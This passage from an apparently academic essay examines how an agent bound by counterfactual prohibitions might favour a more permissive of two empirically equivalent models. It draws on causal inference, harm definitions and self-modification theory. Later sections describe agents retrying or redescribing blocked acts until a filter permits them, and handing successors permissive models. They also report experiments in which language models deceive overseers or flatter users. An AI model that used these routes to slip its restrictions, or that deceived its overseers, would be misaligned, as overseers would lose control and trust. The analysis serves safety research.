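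Measuring $U$ would distinguish the two models. If the trait turned out to be a gene and doctors could test for it, they could treat a single carrier and see whether the carrier lived. The models are equivalent only for an agent whose records contain only treatments and outcomes.

Indirect evidence about $U$ can also be enough. In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl (2021) start with a trial in which 10% of patients die in each arm. This result fits a model in which the drug affects nobody and another in which it saves 10% and kills a different 10%. They then imagine a survey of patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug, all of whom survived. The survey rules out the first model, under which 10% would have died whatever they chose. The patients' choices were therefore evidence of how they would respond to the drug.

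In their more realistic example, a drug raises survival in a trial from 21% to 49%, for men and women alike. Outside the trial, 70% of men choose the drug, and 70% of men survive whether they choose it or avoid it. Men who choose the drug and survive therefore make up 49% of all men (70% of 70%). The same share survives when every man gets the drug, so the men who avoid it would all die if they took it. Those who avoid it and survive make up 21% of all men (70% of 30%), so the drug would kill 21% of men. For women, the figures outside the trial are different, and the same calculation gives a risk of zero, even though the trial showed no difference between the sexes.

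This works only if the drug acts the same way whether people choose it or a trial assigns it, and only if their choices happen to reveal a lot. According to a formal result in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), whenever such data determine a positive probability of harm, knowing what each patient would have chosen is enough to tell either that the drug cannot harm that patient or that it cannot help. The men fit this pattern because the drug could not harm those who would choose it and could not help those who would avoid it. In those cases a doctor could obey the rule by asking patients what they would choose, which is an observation. In Bareinboim and colleagues' version of the two models, a separate coin toss decides who takes the treatment, so the choices reveal nothing about $U$.

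### How much a trial leaves open

Model 1 and Model 2 are the two ends of a range. If $p$ is the survival rate with treatment and $q$ the rate without it, a trial shows only that

$$\max(0,\,q-p)\;\le\;P(Y_0=1,\;Y_1=0)\;\le\;\min(q,\,1-p)$$

The upper limit holds because every patient the treatment kills is someone who would survive without it and dies with it. The lower limit holds because if the treatment lowers the survival rate, it must kill at least that share of patients. When both rates are one half, the limits are 0 and one half. Any value in between is possible if some patients respond as in Model 1 and the rest as in Model 2.

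Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, calculate these limits for rates of 49% and 21% and find that the treatment might kill between 0% and 21% of patients. Measuring more about the patients can narrow the range, but it shrinks to a single value only if the outcome of one of the two options is certain, for example if nobody survives without treatment. They call such certainty a most unusual state of affairs.

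They give the calculation to criticise its use. In their view, a doctor should choose the treatment with the higher survival rate among similar patients, without asking what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment. They doubt that a patient even has a definite pair of outcomes, $Y_0$ and $Y_1$, unless the laws of nature fix the whole future. They also think that the assumptions behind Mueller and Pearl's method almost never hold in practice. Their simplest objection, an ethical one, is that choosing by survival rates saves as many patients as the available information allows, so more people die whenever another rule chooses differently.

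This is a strong argument against using the rule to run a hospital. If the agent refused to treat because of the possible 21%, 28 more patients in every hundred would die. But a restriction is meant to hold even when breaking it would serve the goal, and many people want a rule that forbids killing one patient to save another. The doubt about whether definite outcomes exist is harder to answer in general, although in the treatment example a test for the gene would show that they do.

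### Seeing, doing and imagining

The treatment models illustrate a general result about causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Questions at the first level are about what we can learn by watching, such as how likely survival is among people who take the drug. Questions at the second level are about what happens when we intervene, such as how likely survival is if everyone is given the drug. Questions at the third level are counterfactual, such as whether a patient who took the drug and died would have lived without it.

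Answers at the first two levels can point in opposite directions. In a model from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of those who take a drug survive, against 32% of those who do not. But if everyone took it, 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. The drug helps patients with a natural resistance to the disease and harms the rest, and doctors prescribe it mainly for a symptom that only resistant patients have. An agent that can run experiments can discover such a difference. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies models that fit the same history but disagree about interventions, and measures how far one must depart from what has already happened to tell them apart.

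No experiment reaches the third level directly, because nobody can treat a patient, watch her die, and then go back and withhold the treatment. Bareinboim and colleagues prove in their Causal Hierarchy Theorem that for almost every causal model, some other model matches it on all questions at one level and differs from it at the next. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. To build the other model, they take two settings of the hidden variables and, with a small probability, swap how the system responds in them. They choose a swap that leaves the result of every experiment unchanged but changes how outcomes with and without treatment pair up in individual patients.

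In some cases, though, an experiment does settle every counterfactual question. If a patient survives exactly when treated, so that $Y=X$, a trial shows 100% survival in the treated arm and 0% in the control arm, which rules out any effect of a hidden trait on survival.

The theorem shows that at least one counterfactual question stays open, but a given rule may depend on one that the data can settle. The theorem also concerns only what data show without other assumptions. Pearl's short note *3 layer causal hierarchy* adds that one can compute a counterfactual from the equations that govern a system, or from some of their properties. A pharmacologist who knows how the drug works in the body may therefore be able to answer the question. But that knowledge must come either from further observations, in which case the models were not equivalent for the pharmacologist, or from an assumption that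 observations do not test.

Many of the rules that restrict an agent are counterfactual. Killing, harming, preventing and depriving all seem to involve a comparison between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. Two models that agree about every experiment can still disagree about what would have happened otherwise, and therefore about what such rules forbid.

### Who caused the harm

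Many rules forbid causing a bad outcome, so applying them means deciding which of several events caused it. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) use models made of variables and equations that show how the variables depend on one another. They say that once someone has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations are correct, and experiments can in principle check them. But the choice of variables is partly subjective, so judgments about causes are too.

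Their best-known example involves two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. In a model with three variables (whether Suzy throws, whether Billy throws and whether the bottle shatters), the children play identical roles and both throws count as causes. If one adds variables for which rock hits the bottle, only Suzy's throw counts as a cause. A rule against causing damage would cover Billy's throw in the first model but not in the second. The two models are not empirically equivalent if a camera can record which rock hits, since only the second model predicts this.

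A harder case involves two stories whose equations have the same form. In the first, lightning strikes and someone drops a match, and either would be enough to start a forest fire. It seems right to call both of them causes of the fire. In the second, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee, a bodyguard puts in an antidote anyway, and the victim lives. Either the assassin's restraint or the antidote would have been enough, yet most people would not call the antidote a cause of the victim's survival. A definition of cause that uses only the equations cannot treat the two stories differently.

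Halpern and Hitchcock therefore add a ranking of possible situations by how normal they are. When they test whether an event was a cause, they consider only alternatives at least as normal as what actually happened. Poisoning is abnormal, so the antidote no longer counts as a cause. But the ranking does not affect any prediction, so two models with the same equations and probabilities but different rankings are empirically equivalent, even though they can differ on who caused what. Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge that a modeller can defeat any causal claim by ranking the actual situation as more normal than every alternative on which the claim depends.

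People judge what is normal by how often things happen, by morality, by the policies of institutions and by how organs or machines are supposed to work. These judgments influence what people call a cause. In one experiment, participants read about a department where administrative assistants were allowed to take pens and professors were not. They were more likely to name a professor's taking a pen as a cause than an assistant's. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) holds that people can defend and criticise norms on rational grounds. Evidence can correct a ranking of what is normal if the ranking is based on frequency. Critics of a ranking based on morality or policy have to argue about values or rules, because no failed prediction will show that the ranking is wrong.

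Adding variables to a model can change what counts as a cause, just as changing the ranking can. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern 2014) starts with two unrelated events, say a program sending a message while an alarm sounds. Suppose we add a switch that is always on when the alarm sounds, and that with the switch off, the alarm would sound only if the program sent the message. All the original relations between message and alarm remain. But Halpern's definition allows us to test for a cause while holding other variables at values they did not take, so the message now counts as a cause of the alarm. Adding another variable can reverse this result, adding one more can restore it, and Halpern proves that the answer can alternate forever. An agent that could neither see nor set the added variables would have no evidence about which model to use.

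Halpern also proves that taking normality into account can stop the alternation. If it is abnormal for each new variable to take any value except the one its equation gives, then adding variables can turn a single event from a cause into a non-cause but not back again. He calls this assumption strong but often reasonable, because people usually leave out variables that have their expected values. The assumption limits the effect of choosing different variables by restricting the choice of normality ranking, which the evidence does not determine either.

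Harm also depends on a choice of default. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) give each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the person concerned. An act harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse than some alternative act would have caused and that also falls below a default utility. The default separates harming people from merely failing to benefit them. For example, a diner who leaves no tip makes a waiter worse off than a tip would have. Whether this is harm can vary by country, even when the causes, effects and utilities are the same. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, the natural default includes the tip, so the diner has harmed the waiter. In much of Europe the default does not include a tip, so the diner has not harmed the waiter.

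Whether an act counts as harm also depends on which alternatives the model includes. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds. The car is designed on the assumption that a driver needs 10 seconds to react, so it steers into a fence and injures its passenger, Bob. If the model contains only the options of steering into the fence and doing nothing, the car harmed Bob, but the alternative would have been worse. Bob says that he could have steered clear if the car had alerted him. When Beckers and colleagues add that option and assume that Bob is right, the car no longer has the excuse that the alternative was worse, and the result is what they call strict harm. Simulator tests could measure how fast Bob reacts, but they could not settle whether a manufacturer may leave an option out of the comparison because its own design standard excludes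 it.

Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as a strength, since it shows exactly what the parties disagree about. They contrast their approach with that of Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), whose *Counterfactual harm* compares an act with a default action instead of a default utility. Under this approach, if the default is to follow clinical guidelines, a doctor who follows them has harmed nobody, even if the patient has a rare and terrible reaction to the drug. Beckers and colleagues think this is clearly wrong. Richens and colleagues reply that, in simple cases, the rival definition amounts to checking for harm against every possible default action and then applying a cut-off. Under both definitions, someone has to choose the default, because no observation supplies it. That may be acceptable for a court, which can hear both sides argue about the default, but it is more of a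 problem for an agent that has to apply the rule to its own acts.

### Copying and deleting a person

A ban on killing also depends on what it takes for a person to go on existing, and philosophers have proposed rival criteria. Under a psychological criterion, which goes back to John Locke, a later person is the same as an earlier one if the right chain of memories, intentions and character connects them. A physical criterion requires the same body or brain, changing gradually and without a break.

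Suppose a person's mind runs as software, and an agent that manages the hardware copies it to a new machine and then deletes the original. On the psychological criterion, the person has survived and now runs on a different machine. On the physical criterion, one person has died and another has come into existence, so the procedure breaks a ban on killing and a ban on creating people. Asking the copy will not settle which criterion is right, because on both we should expect it to remember its childhood and insist that it survived.

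Timing can matter too. If the agent waits an hour before deleting the original, two people have the same memories. They cannot both be the original person, since they are two different people. Some defenders of the psychological criterion say that the original person ceases to exist at the moment of copying, so making the copy already breaks the ban on killing. Others say that the person stays with the old machine, so only the deletion breaks it.

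The treatment models disagreed about a trait that a better test might reveal, but here the agent could know the state of every circuit and still not know which criterion to use. There may be no further fact to know, as Norton would suspect of models that translate so easily into one another, but the agent still has to decide whether it may delete the original.

### Prohibitions that survive a change of model

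Some rules give the same answer in every equivalent model because they mention only the agent's own acts and its records, and the act $a$ and the history $h$ are the same in every model. Examples are "start no process on a second machine", as long as the rule identifies the machine by its address, and "give no drug unless the patient's file contains a signed form". Rules about predicted rates also give the same answer in every equivalent model. For example, every model that fits the trial gives the same answer about whether a treatment lowers survival, which is the comparison that Dawid and Senn recommend.

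As with the ban on log entries, the trade-off for this stability is that an agent can fake the record. In an example from Arbital, a machine whose goal is to see pictures of diamonds would build a helper to take over the machine's webcam and show it such pictures.

Predictions do not generally determine what a counterfactual rule forbids, but in some cases they do. Suppose a treatment cuts survival from 60% to 40%. By the lower limit given earlier, at least 20% of all patients would live without the treatment but die with it, whatever the hidden traits are. The ban on such killing therefore forbids the treatment in every model that fits the trial. If nobody survives without the treatment, the upper limit on such deaths is zero, so the ban allows it in every such model.

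Other prohibitions hold because the rival criteria happen to agree. Deleting the only copy of a mind ends a person on both the psychological and the physical criterion. Leaving someone worse off than they would be under any plausible default counts as harm whichever default one picks. This agreement is less secure, since it depends on which criteria and defaults are considered. An agent free to add its own could propose that a person survives as long as a backup of their messages from last year does.

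## How a goal can come to choose the model

An agent with two equally good models gains something by using the one that permits a profitable act. Whether that gain gives it a reason to switch depends on how it applies its restriction. Suppose the program's job is worth 10 units of value if it uses one machine and 14 if it starts the linked process on a second. Write $Q(a)$ for the value the program expects from act $a$, and assume this value depends only on what the program will observe, so that equivalent models agree about it. Suppose also that the program uses its ban as a filter: it removes every act that its current model puts in the prohibited category and takes the best of the rest. The value available to it under model $M$ is then

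$$V_M=\max_{a:\;C_M(h,a)=0}Q(a)$$

The value is 10 under the two-agent model and 14 under the one-agent model. Because equivalent models agree on $Q$, their values can differ only through the acts they permit. If one model permits every act the other does and more, its value is at least as high. So a program with a filter has a standing reason to prefer the more permissive of two equivalent models.

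A different program might judge every change to itself by its current goals and concepts. If it currently uses the two-agent model, it predicts that adopting the one-agent model would lead it to start the second process, which it now regards as creating another agent. If it subtracts a penalty of 100 for any forbidden act, present or future, it values switching at $14-100=-86$ and not switching at 10, so it keeps its model.

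### When an agent has no reason to change itself

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved a result of this kind for goals. At each step, their agent picks both an ordinary action and the policy or utility function it will use next. Their main example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface. The agent can type a certain command to replace its utility function with one that gives every situation the top score.

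Whether the agent types the command depends on how it values the future. A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have by then, so it can do no better than to type the command. A "realistic" agent scores the future with its present function and recognizes that its altered self will choose the later moves. That self would have no reason to play well, so the agent does not type the command. Everitt and colleagues also describe an "ignorant" agent, which uses its present function but predicts that it will go on behaving as before, however it modifies itself. It is indifferent to such modifications and may damage itself by accident.

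If a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, the theorem guarantees that every policy the agent later switches to will choose acts that are just as good by the original utility function. This holds even if the agent breaks ties between equally good options arbitrarily.

The program with a filter classifies a future act with whatever model it will have at the time, so it is hedonistic about categories. For this program, adopting a model in which no act counts as prohibited is equivalent to giving everything the top score.

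The theorem does not cover the choice between equivalent models. Everitt and colleagues define utility over acts and observations only, and their agents can rewrite their policy or utility function but not their beliefs. A rule about a machine's address can be expressed in such a utility function, but the ban on creating another agent cannot, because whether the linked process violates it depends on hidden structure.

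One could extend the realistic agent so that it judges future acts by its present categories as well as its present goal. This works if the present categories determine the answer, but they may not. Suppose the program learned the concept "another agent" from examples in which each agent had its own machine, its own task and no link to the others. Both models classify every example the same way. The program can extend the concept to include or exclude the linked process without changing any judgement it has made so far, so its present categories give it no reason to prefer either extension. But by its present goal the permissive extension is worth 14 and the other 10, so an agent that values the future in the realistic way would choose the permissive one.

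### How much evidence a motive can outweigh

A goal can influence the choice of model even in an agent that takes evidence seriously. Suppose the agent gives each model a score that adds value to fit:

$$S(M)=\ln P(h\mid M)+\alpha V_M$$

The first term is the log-likelihood, which measures how well the model predicted the history. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much evidence one unit of value can offset. Evidence is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If the permissive model's value is 4 units higher and the evidence counts against it by 20 nats, it scores higher only when $4\alpha>20$, that is, when $\alpha>5$. That would be an extreme bias, because 20 nats correspond to odds of almost 500 million to one.

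The same 4 units need much less weight when the evidence is weaker:

| Case against the permissive model | Nats | Weight $\alpha$ must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence | 20 | 5 |
| No evidence, but prior odds of 3 to 1 | 1.1 | 0.27 |
| 500 log lines that it predicts at 50% when the true rate is 51% | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Exact tie, even prior odds | 0 | 0 |

(The second row adds the logarithm of the prior probability to the score.) When two models tie exactly, any weight above zero decides between them, so a small bias is hard to detect. If testers see an agent give up a convenient model when there are 20 nats of evidence against it, they learn that the agent's weight is below 5, but such a weight could still settle every tie in favour of permission.

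Economists have arrived at a similar formula for wishful thinking. Mayraz (2011), in *Priors and Desires*, starts from a few simplifying assumptions, for example that wishes cannot alter beliefs about which a person is certain, and that adding the same amount to every payoff changes nothing. He proves that they hold exactly when beliefs have the form

$$\pi(s)\propto p(s)\,e^{\psi f(s)}$$

Here $p(s)$ is the probability that a disinterested person would assign to state $s$, $f(s)$ is the payoff in that state, and $\psi$ measures optimism. Payoff acts like a log-likelihood. With $\psi=0.5$, a payoff difference of 4 multiplies the odds by $e^2\approx7.4$, which raises a 50% probability to 88% without any new information.

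In this model, the payoffs that distort a belief are those a person already has at stake before making a choice. A program that has already started the second process has such a stake in that process being permitted.

Mayraz's application to crime has an awkward consequence for restrictions enforced by a penalty. Harsher punishment gives an optimistic criminal a stronger interest in not being caught, so he also comes to think it less likely, and the punishment may deter him little. Suppose a disinterested observer would give even odds that the linked process breaks the ban, the program has already started it, and the penalty is $\delta$. The program's expected penalty, by its own distorted beliefs, is

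$$\frac{\delta}{1+e^{\psi\delta}}$$

With $\psi=1$, raising the penalty from 1 to 5 lowers this figure from 0.27 to 0.03. Hudson's remedy, a penalty too large for any gain to outweigh, would therefore fail for this type of agent whenever an act could be classified in more than one way.

*Wishful Thinking* (Caplin and Leahy, 2016) derives the exponential form in a simple case of its model by treating belief as a choice. The agent enjoys expecting good outcomes, so it picks the beliefs that maximise expected utility minus a penalty for departing from the objective probabilities. The penalty reflects how readily evidence would lead the agent to reject its chosen beliefs. Caplin and Leahy expect wishful thinking to be strongest where payoffs differ greatly and outcomes are uncertain, including cases where several theories are available and little evidence distinguishes them. Empirically equivalent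 models are the limiting case. No evidence distinguishes them, so any penalty for choosing the convenient one would have to come from the prior.

At the extreme, agents ignore accuracy altogether when choosing a model. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) describes a theory of political narratives by Eliaz and Spiegler, which assumes that people fit each causal model to the data and then adopt whichever predicts the higher utility. One narrative might be that masks reduce infections and are only a small hassle, and another that infections will stay low if everyone stops wearing them. Choosing a model this way corresponds to an unlimited $\alpha$ in the scoring formula. The review calls the theory insightful but its empirical accuracy contested.

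One should also check that an apparent tie is real. Two models with adjustable parameters may both be able to fit the truth but differ in how well they predict while they are learning. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) shows that when both are correctly specified, only the one with the smaller learning coefficient persists, whatever the priors. The coefficient roughly measures a model's effective complexity, and each unit of it adds about $\ln n$ nats to the model's cumulative log loss after $n$ observations. A difference of one half therefore produces a gap of 6.9 nats after a million observations, so the permissive model would need a weight of more than 1.7. The linked-process models can describe the same traffic with the same parameters, and then no such gap arises.

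### Choosing a model as an act

Some agents can choose a model much as they choose any other act. The ARC-AGI-3 agent described earlier rewrites its own world model whenever a prediction fails. Suppose such an agent has several models that have passed its checks, and a filter that permits or blocks acts according to whichever model is loaded. The agent can then choose among these models by value alone, finding the best permitted act under each and loading the model whose best act has the highest value.

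An agent may have good reasons to compare models by value. A rough model that runs in a minute may be more useful than a detailed one that takes an hour, and how much accuracy the agent can give up depends on its goal. But a calculation of each model's usefulness also counts the gains from the acts that the model permits, unless a designer has excluded those gains.

The choice need not be deliberate. A commenter on the forum post *Why Motivated Reasoning?* suggests a mechanism based on planning as inference, in which a planner assumes that things will turn out well and infers what actions it must be taking. If it does this correctly, it changes only the probabilities of its own actions. A sloppy planner also changes the probabilities of things it does not control. For example, someone who wants to keep playing a computer game concludes that staying up will not make him tired. He will discover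 that mistake the next morning, but no later observation would correct a planner that adjusted the probability of "this process is part of me" in the same way.

### Estimates that lean towards reward

Engineers have deliberately used a score with the same form for more than forty years to solve a problem unrelated to restrictions. Suppose an agent can play two slot machines, A, which pays out half the time, and B, which pays out 80% of the time. After a few unlucky tries, the agent estimates that B pays out only 30% of the time. If it always plays the machine that looks better, it will play A forever and never correct its estimate for B.

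Mete, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*, set out the general argument. Suppose an agent repeatedly picks the model with the highest likelihood and acts optimally for it, until it settles on an estimate $\hat M$ and a policy $\hat\pi$. Write $M^*$ for the true model, $J(M,\pi)$ for the long-run average reward of a policy under a model, and $J^*(M)$ for the best reward that a model offers. Then

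$$J^*(\hat M)=J(\hat M,\hat\pi)=J(M^*,\hat\pi)\le J^*(M^*)$$

The first equality holds because the policy is optimal for the estimated model. The second holds because the agent has ample data on the acts it keeps taking, so its estimate is accurate for those acts. The inequality holds because no policy can beat the true optimum. The agent's final estimate can therefore understate the achievable reward but never overstate it.

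In 1982 P. R. Kumar and A. Becker proposed correcting this with an opposite bias. In the version that *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2020) gives, the agent picks the model that maximises

$$\ln P(h\mid M)+\alpha(t)\,J^*(M)$$

The weight $\alpha(t)$ must grow without limit, but more slowly than the amount of data $t$. Evidence against a false model accumulates roughly in proportion to $t$ as long as the agent keeps testing it, so the evidence eventually outweighs the bias. Mete, Singh and colleagues prove that in their version the reward lost while learning grows only logarithmically with time, and the method outperformed two standard methods in their simulations.

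Without a restriction, this bias does not favor any of a set of empirically equivalent models, because they all predict the same reward for every policy. It can favor one if the agent computes $J^*(M)$ over only the policies that $M$ permits. Suppose $J^*(M)$ is then 4 units higher for the permissive model, and the bias has weight $\alpha(t)=\ln t$. If each step provides 0.01 nats of evidence against the permissive model, the bias outweighs the evidence until about step 3,200. If the models are equivalent, the evidence stays at zero while the weight grows, so the permissive model's lead increases forever, even though the same condition on the weight makes the method safe when models can be tested.

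The unbiased method doesn't have this preference. The paper on linear bandits describes it as breaking ties between equally likely models by a fixed order of priority. When the score includes the reward term, models that differ in value no longer tie, so the agent doesn't need the order to choose between them.

Some researchers have studied optimism in agents that must keep a measured cost below a limit. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) gives an example in which an agent that chooses its model optimistically settles into behaviour whose average cost stays above the limit. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) permits violations during learning as long as their total grows more slowly than time, and one of its algorithms is optimistic about the constraint costs too. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025)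 also explores with an optimistic estimate of the safety cost. By contrast, *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) shows that an agent can be optimistic about reward while being pessimistic about safety cost. In all this work the agent can measure the costs, which gives it data for correcting a wrong estimate, but no log line records the cost of having created another agent.

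### Searching until a model permits the act

An agent that gives value no weight in its scores can still end up with a convenient model if it controls when to stop looking. Suppose it proposes a model, checks that it fits the data, and asks whether the planned act is permitted. If the answer is yes, it stops and acts. Otherwise, it proposes another model. If each of 20 models independently permits the act with probability 0.1, the probability that at least one of them does is

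$$1-0.9^{20}\approx0.88$$

With seven models, the agent has a better than even chance of finding one that permits the act, and with 44 the chance is 99%. The agent can check each model honestly. The model it ends up with fits the evidence as well as its rivals do, and somebody who sees only that model cannot tell that the agent discarded nineteen others because they forbade the act.

This probability depends heavily on the models being independent. If the 20 models are minor variants of four basic ones, and variants of the same basic model always agree about the act, the probability falls to $1-0.9^4\approx0.34$. But an agent that builds rival models deliberately does not rely on chance. Chen's procedure of moving content from the ontology into the laws turns the two-agent model into a single-agent model in one step.

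An agent could fall into this kind of search just by being persistent. Many planners treat a blocked step as a failure and try another plan. If a retry can also redescribe the act, the planner will keep redescribing it until a description passes the filter. The same problem arises with a language model that classifies its own acts with some randomness. If it classifies an act as permitted one time in ten and the agent retries after every refusal, the agent has an 88% chance of getting permission within 20 attempts.

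*Why Motivated Reasoning?* explains human rationalisation as a search of this type. Its example is someone playing a computer game at ten in the evening who knows he should go to bed. A short-sighted planner in his brain wants to continue the game and tries out thoughts on a more far-sighted planner until one works, such as the thought that this turn is not a natural stopping point. One commenter adds that such thoughts survive because people rarely receive feedback that proves them wrong, and says that motivated reasoning acts as a tiebreaker on questions that are hard to resolve. Other commenters dispute the post's claim that motivated reasoning is a recent evolutionary accident, and one points out that this account does not obviously explain gamblers' overconfidence. The post's description of how a search can defeat a check does not depend on whether its evolutionary claim is right.

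### Reward that reaches the model during training

In a trained system, reward can shape the categories before the system makes any choice. Consider a network that has to decide internally whether a linked process counts as another agent. It answers "no" with probability $q$, in which case it starts the process and earns 14. Otherwise it earns 10. Its average reward is $10+4q$. Now let $z=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$ be the quantity that training adjusts. The slope of average reward with respect to $z$ is

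$$4\,q(1-q)$$

This is positive for every $q$ between 0 and 1, so training on reward always pushes towards "no". With a step size of 0.1, about 33 average updates raise $q$ from 0.5 to 0.9. Training the network on prediction as well does not counteract this push. A grader who recognises the act and penalises it could make the slope negative, but then the network would be learning the grader's way of counting agents.

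A system's design determines whether reward affects its world model. In systems such as DreamerV3, which learns to play games, the dynamics model learns from recorded experience, and a separate component learns how to act by practising inside the model. *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) deliberately weakens that separation by applying the reward-biased method to DreamerV3. It adds a term that makes imagined transitions more probable when they lead to better outcomes than expected. The term acts on the model's internal states, which its designers do not specify.

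On a benchmark of 26 Atari games with limited practice, the change raised the average score from 97% of the human level to 153%. Two games, Krull and Up N Down, account for nearly all of the gain, and the optimistic version scored lower on 11 of the others. The method looks more convincing on tasks with rare rewards, which it was designed for. The weight on optimism was only 0.0001. In a test on one control task, a weight of 0.1 ruined performance, because a model that overestimates reward leads the agent to act on bad predictions. This limits how far reward can distort a model's predictions, but it doesn't limit the choice between equivalent models, because they all make the same predictions.

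### Choosing a successor's model

An agent may also help choose the model of its successor, which could be a later version of itself or a new agent it builds. Suppose it trains several candidates, discards those that predict badly, and keeps whichever of the rest does best on a set of test jobs. Candidates with the one-agent model score 14 and the others score 10, so it keeps one with the one-agent model. Because the agent chooses among the remaining candidates only by test score, it need not prefer permissive models or even know that the candidates differ in how they count agents.

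A realistic agent with settled categories would reject a successor that it expected to break the ban. But if the ban covers only the agent's own acts, as some of the limits described earlier do, the successor's later acts do not violate it. The agent can then keep its own strict model and give the successor a permissive one.

Small errors can also add up from one version to the next. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, drop the assumption in Everitt and colleagues that the agent always picks the best option. Their agent may pick one that is worse by up to $\epsilon$, and it discounts the future by a factor $\gamma$ per step. In the worst case, the value it loses from step $t$ onwards, after modifying itself along the way, is

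$$\min\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The loss grows because discounting makes a large future loss count for little today. With $\gamma=0.9$, a loss of 1 unit that begins 44 steps from now counts as about 0.01, so an agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 may accept a modification that causes it. At those settings, the loss can reach its maximum of 10 units by step 67. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent will do so badly.

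They find no such growth in an agent that optimises perfectly but has slightly inaccurate knowledge. This is only partly reassuring, because they measure knowledge of the environment by the probabilities an agent gives to its observations, and a successor with an equivalent but more permissive model has no error on that measure. They also remark that when an agent is part of its environment, it may be impossible to define what counts as a self-modification, because no clear boundary separates the two. A rule that an agent must review every modification of itself would then depend on where the agent's model draws that boundary.

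### Models that an agent's own conduct confirms

In the slot-machine example, the agent kept a wrong estimate because it never took the act that would have corrected it. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) use a concept from economics to study how actions and beliefs can support each other in this way. An act produces data, and the agent finds the model that fits those data best among the models it can represent. The act is self-confirming if it looks best under that model.

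They apply this to sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users who are wrong. Suppose users approve of agreement 60% of the time and of honest correction 80% of the time. The system models users with one parameter, $\theta$. Agreement wins approval with probability $\theta$ and honest correction with probability $1-\theta$, so the model cannot represent users who usually approve of both. A system that always agrees gets 60% approval and learns $\theta=0.6$, which fits its data perfectly. The model then predicts that honest correction would win approval only 40% of the time, half the true rate, so the system keeps agreeing.

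An occasional experiment does not free it. If the system agrees in a share $w$ of cases, the best-fitting value is

$$\theta=0.6\,w+0.2\,(1-w)$$

This falls below one half only when $w$ is less than 0.75, so the system would have to be honest more than a quarter of the time before its own model implied that honesty was the better choice. If the model treated the two approval rates as separate numbers, the system would need only enough honest answers to estimate the second one.

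Xu and colleagues also consider an agent that can deceive its overseers at the risk of detection. In their experiment the reward is 10 for honesty, 100 for successful deception and −100 for detected deception, so deception has the higher expected reward if the chance of detection is below 45%. An agent that never deceives gets no data about that chance, so it can't rule out any of the estimates it started with. Whether it stays honest then depends on which estimate it happens to use. An agent that can only consider low risks keeps deceiving however often it is caught, while one that can only consider high risks stays honest even when the true risk is zero.

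They tested this on language models from six families, using system prompts to set the range of risks each agent would consider. Agents with an overconfident prompt deceived almost every time, even when detection was nearly certain. Those with a pessimistic prompt almost never did, even when detection was impossible. Agents with a mixed prompt deceived less as the risk rose, but often continued to deceive above the 45% threshold. The theory predicts this pattern, but ordinary obedience could also explain it, since a prompt that tells a model to believe the risk is tiny may lead it to discount the record of failures in its context. The experiment shows that a model's stated assumptions can override such evidence more clearly than it shows that these beliefs would arise and last by themselves.

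In most of these traps, either the competing models fit equally well only on the data so far, or the agent's model fits badly but the agent has no better one to consider. Enough honest answers, or a richer model of users, would expose the mistake. No such test exists for the linked processes. A program that has adopted the one-agent model may treat months of matching logs as confirmation, even though the two-agent model predicted the same logs.

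## Evidence from people, statistical models and AI agents

To show that a goal settled an agent's choice between models, we need to know what the agent would have chosen with the same evidence but a different goal. Psychologists and economists have made such comparisons with people for decades, and researchers have recently begun to make them with AI systems. In nearly all of these studies, further observation would have settled the question the subjects faced. The studies therefore show how motives affect uncertain beliefs, which is only a partial guide to how motives would affect a choice between models that no observation could distinguish.

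### People with room to choose

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the social psychologist Ziva Kunda reviewed the early experiments. She argued that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and they believe it only if they succeed. The motive affects which memories they search for and which rules of inference they apply. Because they don't notice this, they think they are being objective.

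In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article that said caffeine was a health risk for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little, while men showed no such difference. In another experiment, some students were told that extraversion helps people succeed, and others that introversion does. They shifted their self-descriptions towards the favoured trait, but only as far as their existing knowledge of themselves allowed. On Kunda's account, people are held back by evidence against the conclusion they want, and there is no such evidence when two models are empirically equivalent.

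Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) object to many studies of politically motivated reasoning because people with different motives often have different prior beliefs too. The same objection applies to the caffeine experiment. A woman who has drunk coffee for years without harm has some reason to doubt the article, whatever she would like to be true. The extraversion experiment avoids this problem because the researchers chose which message each student heard.

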